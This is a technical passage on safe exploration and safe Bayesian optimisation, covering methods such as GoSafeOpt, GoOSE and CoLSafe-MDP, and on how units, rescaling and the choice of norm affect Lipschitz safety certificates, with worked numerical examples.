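Baumann and colleagues used GoSafe to tune two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. The controller has to keep the pole upright. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, the third stage found a separate safe region with a slightly better controller. The backup took over in most third-stage trials, but the pole never fell in any run. A standard constrained method, which permits unsafe trials, found a similar controller within 28 trials in one run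 and 18 in another, with 10 and 7 failures respectively. Avoiding every failure thus took well over a hundred extra trials for a small improvement, which could be larger or smaller on another machine.

GoSafe divides the state space into a grid and explores it deliberately, which becomes impractical beyond about three state variables. GoSafeOpt avoids this by recording the states the system passes through during ordinary safe trials. If a controller has taken the system safely onward from a state once, it can do so again, however the system reached it, so each safe trial supplies a backup controller for every state along its path.

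During a trial outside the safe set, GoSafeOpt compares the current state z with the stored states. It lets the trial continue only if some stored state zₛ, with controller setting xₛ, satisfies

low(xₛ) ≥ L_z · (‖z − zₛ‖ + Ξ),

with the threshold at zero. L_z is a Lipschitz constant for changes in the state, and Ξ is the farthest that the state can move between two sensor readings. This is the usual certificate in the space of states, with the radius shortened by Ξ. If the backup has a margin of 0.3, L_z is 2 per metre and Ξ is 0.05 metres, the stored state has to be within 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1 metres. Once no stored state is close enough for every constraint, the algorithm switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin.

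The method needs several assumptions that SafeOpt does not:

- The operator can observe the state throughout the trial and change controllers in the middle of it.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and the controller, not on the earlier history.
- Someone knows both L_z and Ξ.
- The constraint applies to each moment separately, like the distance to a wall. A limit on the total wear over a trial would not qualify, because a backup cannot undo the wear that has already occurred.

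Even under these assumptions, the search may never find the best setting. Baumann and colleagues guarantee finding it only if its path stays away from the border of the region with known backups, because a backup interrupts any path that comes too close.

Sukhija and colleagues ran GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with six state variables and two tuning parameters. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller, because it was already close to the best in its region. GoSafeOpt found the separate region and came within 0.007 of the best normalised score a grid search found. On average over 20 runs, 99.9% of its trials were safe. The failures occurred while it explored locally, as SafeOpt does, not while it crossed the gap between regions.

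In three runs of 50 trials on a real robot arm with a wall beside its path, neither GoSafeOpt nor a SafeOpt variant for larger parameter spaces failed, and GoSafeOpt found the better controller. Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task has separate safe regions. They concede that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice, and they used a simulator to find a range for the kernel parameters, for β, and for the distance rule that triggers the backup.

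### Expanding only where a candidate needs it

In the run on eleven settings, SafeOpt tested setting 1 solely to find out whether it could certify setting 0. By then, the model's upper bound on the value at setting 0 was 2.0, and setting 3 had returned 2.1, so the test could not have led to a better setting.

StageOpt (Sui et al., 2018) first expands the safe set and then optimises within it, whereas SafeOpt interleaves the two. This is simpler but does not avoid needless expansion. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) criticises both algorithms for treating the size of the safe set as a goal in itself. In the paper's illustration, StageOpt makes many measurements near the threshold even though the maximum lies in a region already known to be safe.

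Their alternative, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on for any ordinary optimiser. It maintains a pessimistic set of settings that it has certified and uses the upper bounds to calculate an optimistic set of settings that it might still certify. The optimiser proposes a candidate from the optimistic set without otherwise considering safety. If the candidate is already certified, GoOSE lets the optimiser test it. If not, GoOSE measures certified settings that could extend the safe set towards the candidate, starting with the most uncertain, until it either certifies the candidate or rules it out. If it rules the candidate out, the optimiser has to propose another.

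In the example, an optimiser that always proposes the setting with the highest upper bound would not propose setting 0, so GoOSE would skip the trial at setting 1. But if the optimiser keeps proposing distant settings, GoOSE may still have to explore the whole reachable safe set, and its worst-case number of safety measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's. Like the other methods, GoOSE also stops at an unsafe gap.

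Turchetta and colleagues compared the three algorithms on functions sampled from a Gaussian process, 40 with one variable and 10 with two. GoOSE approached the best reachable value fastest, and its advantage was greater with two variables. This makes sense, because the edge of the safe set then contains many more settings that are irrelevant to the optimum. In these experiments, the researchers certified settings from the confidence bounds alone because the Lipschitz constant of an unknown function is hard to estimate.

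### Agents that have to travel between settings

So far, the experimenter could try any certified setting next. When the settings are places or states, certifying the state itself is not enough, because the system must also be able to reach it and leave it safely. A Mars rover, for example, cannot jump to a certified patch of ground, because it has to drive there and then drive on.

Turchetta and colleagues describe the available moves as a graph, with an arrow from one state to another if the agent can go directly from the first to the second. They admit a state only if it has a certificate and the agent can both reach it and get back from it through certified states. A flat ledge on a cliff has a certificate but is excluded if every way to it is too steep. A sandy hollow with a gentle way in and a steep way out is excluded because the rover, though safe on arrival, would have to leave by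 an uncertified route or stay for good.

One experiment with GoOSE simulated a rover on terrain models of 16 sites on Mars, with a safety constraint on the steepness between neighbouring points. To find a first safe path to its target, GoOSE needed 30% of the measurements that an earlier algorithm without a target needed. Another goal-directed method needed 38% of that number, but required much less driving than GoOSE.

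Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep the three tests but replace the Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety value at a state as a weighted average of the readings within a distance λ. The estimate can be wrong for two reasons: f may differ by up to Lλ between the state and its neighbours, and the readings contain noise. The error bound adds the two:

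error ≤ Lλ + (a noise term that shrinks as readings accumulate).

Each new reading changes only the sums for nearby states, so an update takes the same time however many readings there are. The drawback is that the term Lλ doesn't shrink while λ stays fixed. A Gaussian process with a suitable kernel can estimate a value more and more accurately, but here the lower bound stays at least Lλ below the estimate, apart from the effect of intersecting earlier intervals.

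Murali and colleagues assume a finite set of states, a known Lipschitz constant, a known safe starting set, noise with known limits on its spread, and moves that always have the expected result. They do not need a bound on the RKHS norm. Under these assumptions they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, stops exploring after a finite number of moves, and then collects nearly the best total reward available within the safe states.

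"Nearly" can include a large shortfall. The shortfall is at most 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and b is an error level that the user must set above Lλ. With the experimental values L = 0.08, λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a shortfall of more than 16. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step would have a discounted total of 100.

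The new algorithm explored a grid of Martian terrain with 0.79 seconds of computing, compared with 10.73 seconds for an older method based on Gaussian processes. It entered no unsafe states, while the older method entered one. Murali and colleagues also report that it certified nearly three times as many states, 1,979 against 674, but this comparison is hard to interpret because a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells. They acknowledge that the algorithm expands its safe set more cautiously and needs more measurements, so it suits a rover with a weak processor better than a machine on which every trial is expensive.

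A rover on ice may not end up where it was heading. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, allow random moves, provided that the agent knows the probability of each outcome and can always observe where it is. They also assume a Lipschitz safety function and a starting set within which the agent can remain safe with certainty. Randomness makes the tests for arriving and returning stricter:

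- To head for a new state, the agent needs an action whose every possible outcome is certified and allows a return. If the rover aims at one cell and may slide into the next, both cells have to pass.
- To count as allowing a return, a state must offer a way back to the known safe set that succeeds with probability 1 and never risks leaving the certified states. The way back may be arbitrarily long, since a slip can force the agent to start again.

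To find the states from which the agent can return to the safe set, the algorithm starts with all the certified states. It keeps those from which the agent has some chance of returning with no risk of leaving the certified states. It then repeats the check on the states it kept, now requiring no risk of leaving those states, and continues until it removes no more. From every remaining state, the agent has some chance of returning, and a failed attempt leaves it in a state from which it can try again. With finitely many states, the agent must eventually succeed.

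This construction requires a finite list of states. For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues assume normally distributed movement errors and drop the test of whether the agent can return. The agent still avoids states it considers unsafe, but it may end up somewhere it cannot safely leave, and the method no longer guarantees that the agent finishes its task. They tested the approach in simulation and on a robot arm that handles unknown objects.

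### When the agent can decline to act

All these agents choose where to go next. A system that receives its inputs from outside, such as a medical robot that sees patients as they arrive, instead chooses whether to act on each input. Liaw and Plaut (2026) study this problem under a Lipschitz assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. On each round the agent sees an input x and either abstains, which always earns 0, or commits to a policy that it learned earlier, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes the payoff of committing only when it commits.

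The model treats the origin as the one fully familiar input. Committing there has a positive reward, so the origin serves as the safe seed. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. Because the reward for committing is L-Lipschitz, committing cannot be disastrous on an input slightly different from the origin, but it can be on a very different one.

Liaw and Plaut measure performance by **regret**, the total shortfall against an agent that makes the better choice in every round. They look for algorithms with sublinear regret, meaning the average shortfall per round tends to zero over time. They first prove two impossibility results.

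Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − L‖x‖ and the inputs come from a distribution so spread out that their average distance from the origin is infinite. A reckless agent that always commits on the first round, as many standard algorithms do to learn something, then has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

The other shows that caution is not always enough. Suppose there are T rounds and every input lies at distance T from the origin. The Lipschitz assumption allows committing to earn either 1 every time or 1 − LT. With L = 1 and T = 100, a single commitment loses 99 in the bad case, while abstaining throughout forgoes 100 in the good case. The agent cannot tell the cases apart without committing, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. This is another form of the unsafe gap, because nothing the agent can safely observe is informative about the inputs it receives.

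Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear expected regret for inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It abstains outside a trusted region around the origin, whose radius grows with the number of rounds. Inside the region, it commits unless it can already certify from the evidence that committing is harmful. The regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input variables, so they consider it meaningful mainly when there are few variables.

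Inside the trusted region, this algorithm keeps acting until it has a certificate of harm, whereas SafeOpt acts only when it has a certificate of safety. The algorithm can therefore make mistakes, but the Lipschitz constant and the radius together limit the harm from each one. That is acceptable if good rounds can make up for a bad one of limited size, but not if the experimenter can allow no unsafe trials.

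## Units, rescaling and normalisation of the variables

The Lipschitz constant L is a change in safety divided by a distance, so a value such as "L = 0.5" is incomplete without its units, just as "a speed of 50" is. In the run on eleven settings, L was 1 per step. If f is the clearance from a wall in metres and the setting is a temperature, L is in metres per degree.

With a single variable, changing the units does not change the certified region as long as L is converted too. A limit of 0.5 per °C is the same as 0.278 per °F, because a difference of one degree Celsius is 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is 2 °C or 3.6 °F, which is the same interval of temperatures. Moving the zero point, as when converting Celsius to kelvin, has no effect, since distances depend only on differences.

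### When rescaling changes nothing

The same holds for any number of variables if the change multiplies every distance by the same factor c. Let d'(x, x') = c · d(x, x') and L' = L/c. Then for every pair of settings

L' · d'(x, x') = (L/c) · c · d(x, x') = L · d(x, x').

The Lipschitz condition and the certificate depend on L and d only through the product L · d(x, x'), which does not change when d' = c · d and L' = L/c. So f satisfies the condition with L' and d' exactly when it does with L and d, and the inequality y − E − L' · d'(x, x') ≥ h holds for the same settings as y − E − L · d(x, x') ≥ h. The certified radius is multiplied by c, but so is every distance, so the same settings lie within it. The reachable safe set also stays the same, because it is built by repeating such tests.

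The polystyrene reactor of Bunin and François is one such case. Its two switching times range from 50 to 450 seconds and from 600 to 1,000 seconds. Bunin and François rescale each to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lower limit and dividing by 400. They also divide the molecular-weight constraint by 4 million and use L = 3, which is 3 × 4,000,000 / 400 = 30,000 grams per mole per second in the original units. If a batch exceeds the required molecular weight by 300,000 grams per mole, the certified radius is therefore 300,000 / 30,000 = 10 seconds. In scaled units, the excess is 0.075 and the radius is 0.075 / 3 = 0.025, which also corresponds to 0.025 × 400 = 10 seconds.

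Dividing the constraint by 4 million is a change on the output side, where the safety function, the threshold, the noise bound and L all have to change together. Suppose the experimenter replaces f by αf + β, with α > 0. The readings become αy + β, the threshold becomes αh + β, the noise bound becomes αE and the Lipschitz constant becomes αL. The shift β leaves E and L alone because both describe differences. The certificate is then

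(αy + β) − αE − αL · d(x, x') ≥ αh + β,

and subtracting β and dividing by α gives back the original inequality.

In the earlier example, a reading of 3, a noise bound of 0.5, a threshold of 0 and L = 2 gave a radius of 1.25. If the readings are in metres and the experimenter switches to centimetres, the numbers become 300, 50, 0 and 200, and the radius is still 1.25. Converting only the reading would give a radius of (300 − 0.5) / 2, or nearly 150.

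In global optimisation, an algorithm is *strongly homogeneous* if it evaluates the same sequence of points for αf + β as for f. *On strong homogeneity of a class of global optimization algorithms* (Sergeyev, Kvasov and Mukhametzhanov, 2018) proves this property for a class of one-variable methods, including some that estimate the Lipschitz constant from observed values, so that the estimate scales with them. DIRECT, a widely used algorithm that repeatedly subdivides the search range, lacks the property. LoSBO takes h, E and L from the user as fixed numbers, so it behaves the same after rescaling only if the user converts all three. A missed conversion in a safe search can lead to an unsafe trial, whereas an ordinary optimiser that lacks strong homogeneity may search less efficiently after a change of scale.

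The invariance is mathematically exact, but rounding can break it on a computer. Sergeyev and colleagues multiplied a test function by 10⁻¹⁷ and added 1. The original function has its lowest value, about −12, at three points: −6.775, −0.491 and 5.792. After the rescaling, the computed minimum was at −8.194, because double-precision arithmetic rounds 1 + 10⁻¹⁷ to 1 and most of the function's shape was lost. Everyday conversions, such as seconds to minutes, are far less extreme.

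### Variables with different units

Suppose an engineer tunes a heating process with two variables, temperature and time. The safety value changes by at most 0.5 per °C at a fixed time and by at most 0.001 per second at a fixed temperature. After subtracting the noise bound, the engineer finds that a trial has a safety margin of 1. From that trial, the engineer could change the temperature alone by 2 °C, or the time alone by 1,000 seconds, before the margin could run out.

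A single Lipschitz constant needs a single distance over temperature T and time t, and the Euclidean distance √(ΔT² + Δt²) adds squared degrees to squared seconds. The choice of units therefore determines how much a change in one variable counts relative to a change in the other. A change of 1 °C counts as much as a change of 1 second if time is measured in seconds, but as much as 60 seconds if time is measured in minutes.

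If f changes by at most a per unit of the first variable and b per unit of the second, the smallest Lipschitz constant that these limits guarantee is L = √(a² + b²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a|ΔT| + b|Δt| is at most L times the Euclidean distance, and a function that changes at the full rate in both variables reaches this bound in one direction. When a is much larger than b, L is almost equal to a. In degrees and seconds, L = √(0.5² + 0.001²), which is 0.500001. The certified radius is therefore 2, which allows a change of 2 °C alone or 2 seconds alone. Lengthening the heating by 3 seconds is not certified, although it could lower the safety value by at most 0.003.

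With time measured in minutes, the second limit is 0.06 per minute, and L rises only to 0.504. The radius is 1.99, which now means 1.99 °C or 1.99 minutes (119 seconds). A third option is to express each variable as a fraction of its search range. With ranges of 40 °C and 1,000 seconds, the limits become 20 and 1 per full range, L is 20.02 and the radius is 0.05 of a range.

| Variables in | 1 °C counts as | L | Reach in temperature | Reach in time | Certified area |
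|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| °C and seconds | 1 s | 0.500 | 2.0 °C | 2 s | 13 °C·s |
| °C and minutes | 60 s | 0.504 | 1.99 °C | 119 s | 743 °C·s |
| fractions of 40 °C and 1,000 s | 25 s | 20.02 | 2.0 °C | 50 s | 313 °C·s |

On a graph of temperature against time, each certified region is an ellipse whose area is π times the product of its two reaches. Switching from seconds to minutes makes this area 59 times as large, even though the engineer knows the same things about the process in all three rows.

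This is because a single Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest direction, which in all three rows is close to the temperature direction. The constant sets the certified radius, and the same number applies to time in whatever unit time is measured. A larger unit of time therefore stretches the region along the time axis while barely reducing the radius, until time becomes the steep variable. In degrees and hours, the limit on the slope in time is 3.6 per hour, and the certificate reaches 990 seconds but only 0.28 °C.

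All of these certificates are valid because each uses a constant that is correct for its own distance. The larger region is no riskier than the smaller one, and the engineer may use all the regions together. Choosing the best exchange rate is part of choosing the norm.

The choice of units can also determine whether the search moves at all. If the candidate heating times are 30 seconds apart, a radius of 2 seconds does not reach the next one. With temperature in degrees and time in seconds, this reading can therefore certify other temperatures but no other heating time. With time in minutes, it certifies the next three heating times in either direction.

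### Keeping the old constant after normalising

Optimisation programs commonly rescale every variable to the range 0 to 1. *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, which deals with ordinary constraints, does this before fitting its Gaussian process. Menn and colleagues did the same for each parameter of their car's steering controller.

Suppose the engineer enters L = 0.5, which is correct for degrees and seconds, and the program then rescales both variables to this unit box without converting the constant. With a margin of 1, the program calculates a radius of 1 / 0.5 = 2. The longest distance in the box is its diagonal, about 1.41, so the program classifies every setting as safe after a single reading.

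The safety value could fall by 20 over the full temperature range and by another 1 over the full range of times. If the first trial was in one corner of the box, the program would approve the opposite corner even though it could be 20 below the threshold. The correct radius is 0.05, forty times smaller.

The reverse mistake is to calculate L = 20.02 for the unit box and then use it with degrees and seconds. This gives a radius of 0.05 °C or 0.05 seconds. The mistake is harmless, and the engineer will probably notice it because the search hardly moves. The dangerous version is harder to notice because it looks like fast progress at first.

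An easy check is to multiply L by the longest distance in the search range, which gives the largest change in safety that the assumption allows between any two settings. With the unconverted constant, this is 0.5 × 1.41 = 0.71. The engineer would be assuming that heating the process by 40 °C changes its safety value by less than 0.71, when the known limit is 20. If the product is smaller than the margin at the safe seed, the assumption implies that every setting is safe before the search begins, so a safe search would be pointless.

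### The search range as a unit of length

After normalisation, the unit of distance is the width of the search range, which is often a matter of judgement. Menn and colleagues set the bounds for their controller parameters from expert knowledge and experience with the controller. For the constraint that kept the car within 2 metres of its path, they used L = 4 when tuning one parameter on the test vehicle and L = 10 when tuning three. L = 4 means that moving the parameter across its whole range changes the largest tracking error by at most 4 metres. A margin of 1 metre then certifies a quarter of the range in each direction, or a tenth with L = 10. Anyone applying these constants to a similar car also needs the bounds.

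If the engineer in the heating example widens the temperature range from 40 °C to 80 °C and changes nothing else, the process stays the same, but the safety value can now change by up to 40 over the full range instead of 20. If the program keeps L = 20.02, the radius stays at 0.05, which now corresponds to 4 °C. The safety value can fall by 2 over that distance, which is twice the margin.

Converting L correctly, to 40.01, restores the reach of 2 °C but cuts the reach in time from 50 seconds to 25, because a change of 1 °C now counts as only 12.5 seconds. The certified area falls from 313 to 157 °C·s. Widening the temperature range has therefore halved the certified change in heating time, even though the search may never get near the added temperatures. Widening the time range to 4,000 seconds instead, and keeping the temperature range at 40 °C, would raise the reach in time to 196 seconds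 and the area to about 1,200 °C·s, provided the two limits hold throughout the wider range.

A wider range may also contain steeper parts of f, in which case L has to rise even in the original units. Kim and colleagues tested SafeOpt on a function of two variables, each between −5 and 5, and set L to the steepest gradient found in that square. Because the function is much steeper near the edges than in the safe regions around its peaks, this L made SafeOpt so conservative that it hardly improved on the safe seeds.

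The function is much steeper near the edges of the range. When one variable, x, changes and the other stays fixed, the slope is −2x³ + 16x − 2.5. Its magnitude is 172.5 at x = 5 but 66.5 at x = 4, and smaller still everywhere between −4 and 4. All four peaks lie within 3 units of zero in both variables, so a range from −4 to 4 would have kept every peak and allowed a constant 2.6 times smaller, with certified radii 2.6 times larger. Narrowing the range like this is legitimate if neither the search nor the machine ever goes outside it.

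The second case study of Bunin and François simulates a plant that dissolves gold from ore with cyanide. The two variables are the cyanide flow, which ranges from 10 to 80 kilograms per hour, and the dissolved oxygen, which ranges from 5 to 20 milligrams per kilogram. The plant has to recover at least 75% of the gold. Bunin and François rescale both variables to the unit box, divide the recovery constraint by 0.04 and set L = 4.

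In the original units, L = 4 allows the recovery to change by up to 4 × 0.04 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points, over the full range of either variable. That is 0.23 points per kilogram of cyanide per hour, or 1.07 points per milligram of oxygen per kilogram. One milligram of oxygen per kilogram therefore counts as much as 4.7 kilograms of cyanide per hour, a ratio determined only by the ranges of the two variables. The constants of 4 here and 3 for the polystyrene reactor do not show which process is more sensitive, because they have different units.

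The algorithm in this case study also runs trials near each main setting to estimate how the results change with each variable. These trials are 0.05 away in scaled units, which is 3.5 kilograms of cyanide per hour or 0.75 milligrams of oxygen per kilogram. To keep them safe, each main setting needs a margin of at least 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in scaled units, or 0.8 percentage points of recovery, so it must recover at least 75.8% of the gold.

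In a version with noise, Bunin and François add errors with a standard deviation of 0.07 after the scaling. This is 0.28 percentage points for the recovery and 14 yuan per hour for the operating cost, which they divide by 200. Their noise bound of three standard deviations is 0.21 in scaled units, or 0.84 points of recovery. Using 0.21 as a bound on the unscaled recovery would allow for errors of 21 points and leave almost nothing to certify.

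### Standardising the readings as they arrive

Bunin and François choose their scaling factors before the search, so they need to convert L and the noise bound only once. Many statistical programs instead standardise the readings, subtracting their mean m and dividing by their standard deviation s. *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* does this before fitting its model. In a sequential search, m and s change with every new reading, so the converted threshold (h − m)/s, noise bound E/s and Lipschitz constant L/s change too.

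With h = 0, E = 0.5 and L = 2 again, readings of 3 and 2 have a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In standardised units, the reading of 3 becomes 1, the threshold −5, the noise bound 1 and the Lipschitz constant 4. The certified radius around the first setting is (1 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.25, as before. If a third trial returns 1, the mean falls to 2 and the standard deviation rises to 0.82. The threshold is then −2.45 and the Lipschitz constant 2.45. The radius stays at 1.25 only because the program has converted every quantity again.

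After the first two readings, a program that left the Lipschitz constant at 2 would double the radius to 2.5. This error is dangerous whenever s is below 1, because standardising should then increase the constant. A safe search starts near the seed, where readings tend to be close together, so s is likely to be small at first. A program that instead left the threshold at 0 would treat an average reading as only just safe, so the reading of 3 in the example would certify no other setting.

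Standardising the readings also changes a Gaussian process model, so converting the numbers is not enough. In the run on eleven settings, where β was 3, the model's lower bound far from any reading was −3, well below the threshold. Standardising the readings 3 and 2 and then fitting the same model is equivalent to starting from a prediction of 2.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 in the original units. The lower bound far from the data is then 2.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 1, which is above the threshold. A method that certifies settings from the confidence bounds alone would therefore approve every distant setting after two trials, even though those trials gave no information about them.

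For the same reason, SafeOpt's cones could start too high. In LoSBO, standardising a separate copy of the readings for the model affects only which trial is chosen next.

Menn and colleagues rescaled their objective after every trial so that the values observed so far ran from 0 to 1. This did not affect safety, because the objective was separate from the two safety functions. In the rat experiment, where the muscle response was both the objective and the safety function, the same rescaling would have moved the threshold whenever a trial gave a new highest or lowest response.

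### Scaling in the SafeOpt software

The "scaling" option in the SafeOpt package, a Python implementation of the algorithm, scales the Gaussian processes' uncertainties. It does not normalise the input variables, though a user could easily think so because the documentation describes it as compensating for "different input sizes". The documentation recommends setting it from the maximal variance of each kernel, which concerns the outputs. The package's summary page, SafeOpt's *Safe Bayesian optimization*, explains more clearly that the option accounts for the different magnitudes of several functions.

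SafeOpt needs a scaling option because it tries the setting with the widest interval. When one safety function is in metres and another in radians per second, the widths are not comparable until the program puts them on a common scale. The scaling affects which setting the algorithm tries next, but it does not convert the variables, the safety thresholds or the Lipschitz constants. The user therefore has to supply L in the units of the list of settings and each threshold in the units of its own readings. A further option stops the algorithm from expanding around settings where its estimates are already accurate enough. The scaling does not apply to that option, so its value also has to be in the original units of each function.

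By default, the SafeOpt package uses no Lipschitz constant and certifies settings directly from the confidence intervals, so the units of the variables matter through the kernel's length scales. If a user supplies a constant, the package uses it for both the safe set and the expanders according to the documentation, but only for the expanders according to the summary page. In the second case, the constant would affect where the search explores but not what it certifies. The code repository warns that the package is no longer actively maintained, so users need to check the code themselves.

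The invariance under joint rescaling can be used to test any such program. The user multiplies all the variables and length scales by ten, divides L by ten and runs the program again on the same recorded readings. If the certified settings differ by more than rounding error, some part of the program is using the wrong units.

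## Which norm to use, and separate constants for each variable

After a trial with margin m, the certificate covers every setting within a distance m/L of the tested one. The units determine how much a change of one degree counts relative to a change of one second. The norm determines how changes in several variables combine into one distance, and so sets the shape of the certified region. With two variables, the Euclidean norm gives a disc, the norm that adds the sizes of the changes gives a diamond, and the norm that keeps only the largest change gives a square. A weighted Euclidean norm, which multiplies each change by its own factor before squaring, gives an ellipse. With more variables, the disc becomes a ball, the diamond a polytope (a solid with flat faces), the square a box and the ellipse an ellipsoid.

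Comparing these shapes at the same L would be misleading, because the smallest valid L also depends on the norm.

### The smallest valid constant for each norm

Suppose that f is differentiable and that D is a box, so the straight line between any two settings stays inside it. The gradient of f at a setting is the list of its slopes, g = (g₁, …, gₙ), one for each variable. Along a direction v, f changes at the rate g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ. The steepest rate per unit of distance is the **dual norm** of the gradient:

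‖g‖* = the largest value of g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ over all v with ‖v‖ = 1.

The smallest valid L is the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in D. This value is large enough because the change in f along a line is at most the steepest rate times the line's length. With any smaller constant, f would violate the bound over some short step.

For example, suppose the slopes are at most 3 in the first variable and 4 in the second, both reach these limits at the same setting, and the margin is 10.

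| Norm for distances | Dual norm for slopes | L | Radius | Shape | Certified area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Euclidean | 5 | 2 | disc | 12.6 |
| sum of the changes | largest slope | 4 | 2.5 | diamond | 12.5 |
| largest change | sum of the slopes | 7 | 1.43 | square | 8.2 |

When distance is the sum of the changes in the variables, f falls fastest if only the steepest variable changes, so only the largest slope matters. When distance is the largest single change, every variable can change by that much at once, so their slopes are added together.

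Using the constant from one row with the distance from another can be unsafe. With L = 5 and the largest-change norm, the program would certify a square reaching 2 units in each variable. At a corner of that square, f could fall by 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 14, which exceeds the margin of 10. The error can grow with the number of variables, because a corner of a box is √n times as far from the centre as a face. With ten variables, f could fall by up to 3.2 times the margin. The largest constant, 7, is valid with all three norms in the same units, so it is the safest choice when it is unclear which norm a program uses.

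The largest-change norm suits tolerances because errors in several variables can occur in the same trial. For example, a machine may miss both its set temperature by 0.2 °C and its set time by 50 seconds. With the slopes from the heating example, 0.5 per °C and 0.001 per second, these errors can together shift the safety value by 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.15.

### The best Euclidean scaling

With the Euclidean norm, the engineer still has to choose a unit for each variable. Suppose f changes by at most aᵢ per unit of variable i, and the engineer measures that variable in units of size sᵢ. The slope limit per new unit is aᵢsᵢ, so the guaranteed constant is

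L = √(a₁²s₁² + … + aₙ²sₙ²).

The certified region is an ellipsoid that reaches sᵢm/L along variable i. Its volume is proportional to the product of these reaches. Writing tᵢ = aᵢsᵢ, this product is

mⁿ / (a₁ ⋯ aₙ) × (t₁ ⋯ tₙ) / (t₁² + … + tₙ²)^(n/2).

Only the second factor depends on the chosen units. The geometric mean of the tᵢ² never exceeds their arithmetic mean, with equality only when all the tᵢ are equal. The volume is therefore largest when aᵢsᵢ is the same for every variable. Choosing sᵢ = 1/aᵢ achieves this, and makes each unit the change in variable i that could alter the safety value by 1. Every slope limit then becomes 1, L becomes √n, and the reach along variable i is m/(aᵢ√n).

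In the heating example, the best units are 2 °C and 1,000 seconds. With a margin of 1, the certificate reaches 1.41 °C if only temperature changes, or 707 seconds if only time changes, and the area of its ellipse is about 3,142 °C·s. The earlier choice of degrees and minutes gave an area of 743 °C·s. With the new units, the reach in temperature is 29% smaller, but the reach in time is about six times as long.

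Scaling by the search range achieves this only if f could change by the same amount over the full range of each variable. In the heating example those amounts were 20 and 1, so the unit box gave an area of only 313.

### Using the separate constants directly

The derivation of the best ellipse started from a separate limit for each variable and then combined them into a single L. The engineer can skip that step and certify every change for which

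0.5 · |ΔT| + 0.001 · |Δt| ≤ 1.

This region is a diamond that extends 2 °C or 1,000 seconds from its centre, with an area of 4,000 °C·s. It contains the best ellipse and is 1.27 times as large.

*Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* proves the bound behind the diamond by changing one variable at a time. To get from one setting to another, the engineer imagines changing the temperature first, which lowers f by at most 0.5 · |ΔT|, and then the time, which lowers it by at most another 0.001 · |Δt|. The slope limits must hold at the intermediate setting, but it does not have to be safe, since nobody tries it.

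The diamond is a Lipschitz certificate with constant L = 1 and distance a₁|Δx₁| + … + aₙ|Δxₙ|, which is in units of safety. LoSBO's safety proof therefore applies without change. Converting seconds to minutes doesn't change the distance, because the change in time is divided by 60 and its constant is multiplied by 60.

The diamond is the largest region that these two limits can certify as safe. A function that falls by exactly 0.5 per degree and 0.001 per second in every direction from the trial respects both limits and is unsafe everywhere outside the diamond. The earlier ellipses are all valid, and each lies inside the diamond. Combining the ellipses from every possible choice of units would cover the whole diamond except its four corner points.

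The polytope's advantage over the best ellipsoid grows with the number of variables. By volume, the polytope is 1.7 times as large with three variables, 2.8 times with five and about 11 times with ten. These ratios overstate the benefit for some steps. If only one variable changes, the polytope reaches √n times as far, or 3.2 times with ten variables. If the size of each variable's change times its Lipschitz constant is the same for all variables, the polytope reaches no farther than the ellipsoid.

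*Sufficient Conditions* turns the bound into a rule for step length. Some other algorithm proposes a target, and the experimenter moves towards it by the fraction

K = margin / (a₁|Δx₁| + … + aₙ|Δxₙ|),

or all the way if K is at least 1. With several safety functions, the smallest K applies. Suppose the target in the heating example is 4 °C hotter and 500 seconds longer. The safety value could fall by 2.5 on the way, so K is 0.4 and the next trial is 1.6 °C hotter and 200 seconds longer. The best ellipse would allow 1.37 °C and 171 seconds. A Euclidean certificate in degrees and seconds would allow 0.016 °C and 2 seconds.

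### When a single constant certifies more

Bunin and François give a sufficient condition for the polytope to contain the ball: √(a₁² + … + aₙ²) ≤ L, where a₁, …, aₙ are the separate constants and L is the single Euclidean constant. When this condition holds, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that every setting that passes the single-constant test also passes the test with separate constants.

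The condition can fail if f is never steep in all its variables at once. One example is f(x, y) = −max(3|x|, 4|y|). The separate constants are 3 and 4, and √(3² + 4²) = 5, but at any one setting f slopes in only one variable, so the smallest single constant is 4. With a margin of 10, the disc has a radius of 2.5. The diamond extends only 2 in one diagonal direction but 3.33 along the x-axis, so neither region contains the other. An engineer who knows all three constants can certify a setting if it passes either test.

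### Why engineers can interpret the separate constants

*Sufficient Conditions* argues in its second part, on implementation, that a single Lipschitz constant is too abstract for people who know the plant. The constant is the largest change in a constraint relative to some norm of the change in all the inputs, and even an experienced operator may struggle to give a value that isn't far too large. A separate constant for each input describes how the machine behaves, because it is the most the constrained quantity can rise when that input alone changes by one unit.

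*Sufficient Conditions* illustrates this with a stirred chemical reactor. The operator controls the temperature of the liquid entering the reactor's jacket and the speed of the mixing impeller, and one constraint limits the reactor temperature. If the reactions release or absorb almost no heat, warming the jacket inlet by 10 °C cannot warm the reactor by more than 10 °C, so the constant for the inlet temperature is 1. If experience shows that mixing speed hardly affects the steady temperature, its constant is 0 or a very small number. Using a single constant for this constraint would require a norm that combines degrees with revolutions per minute.

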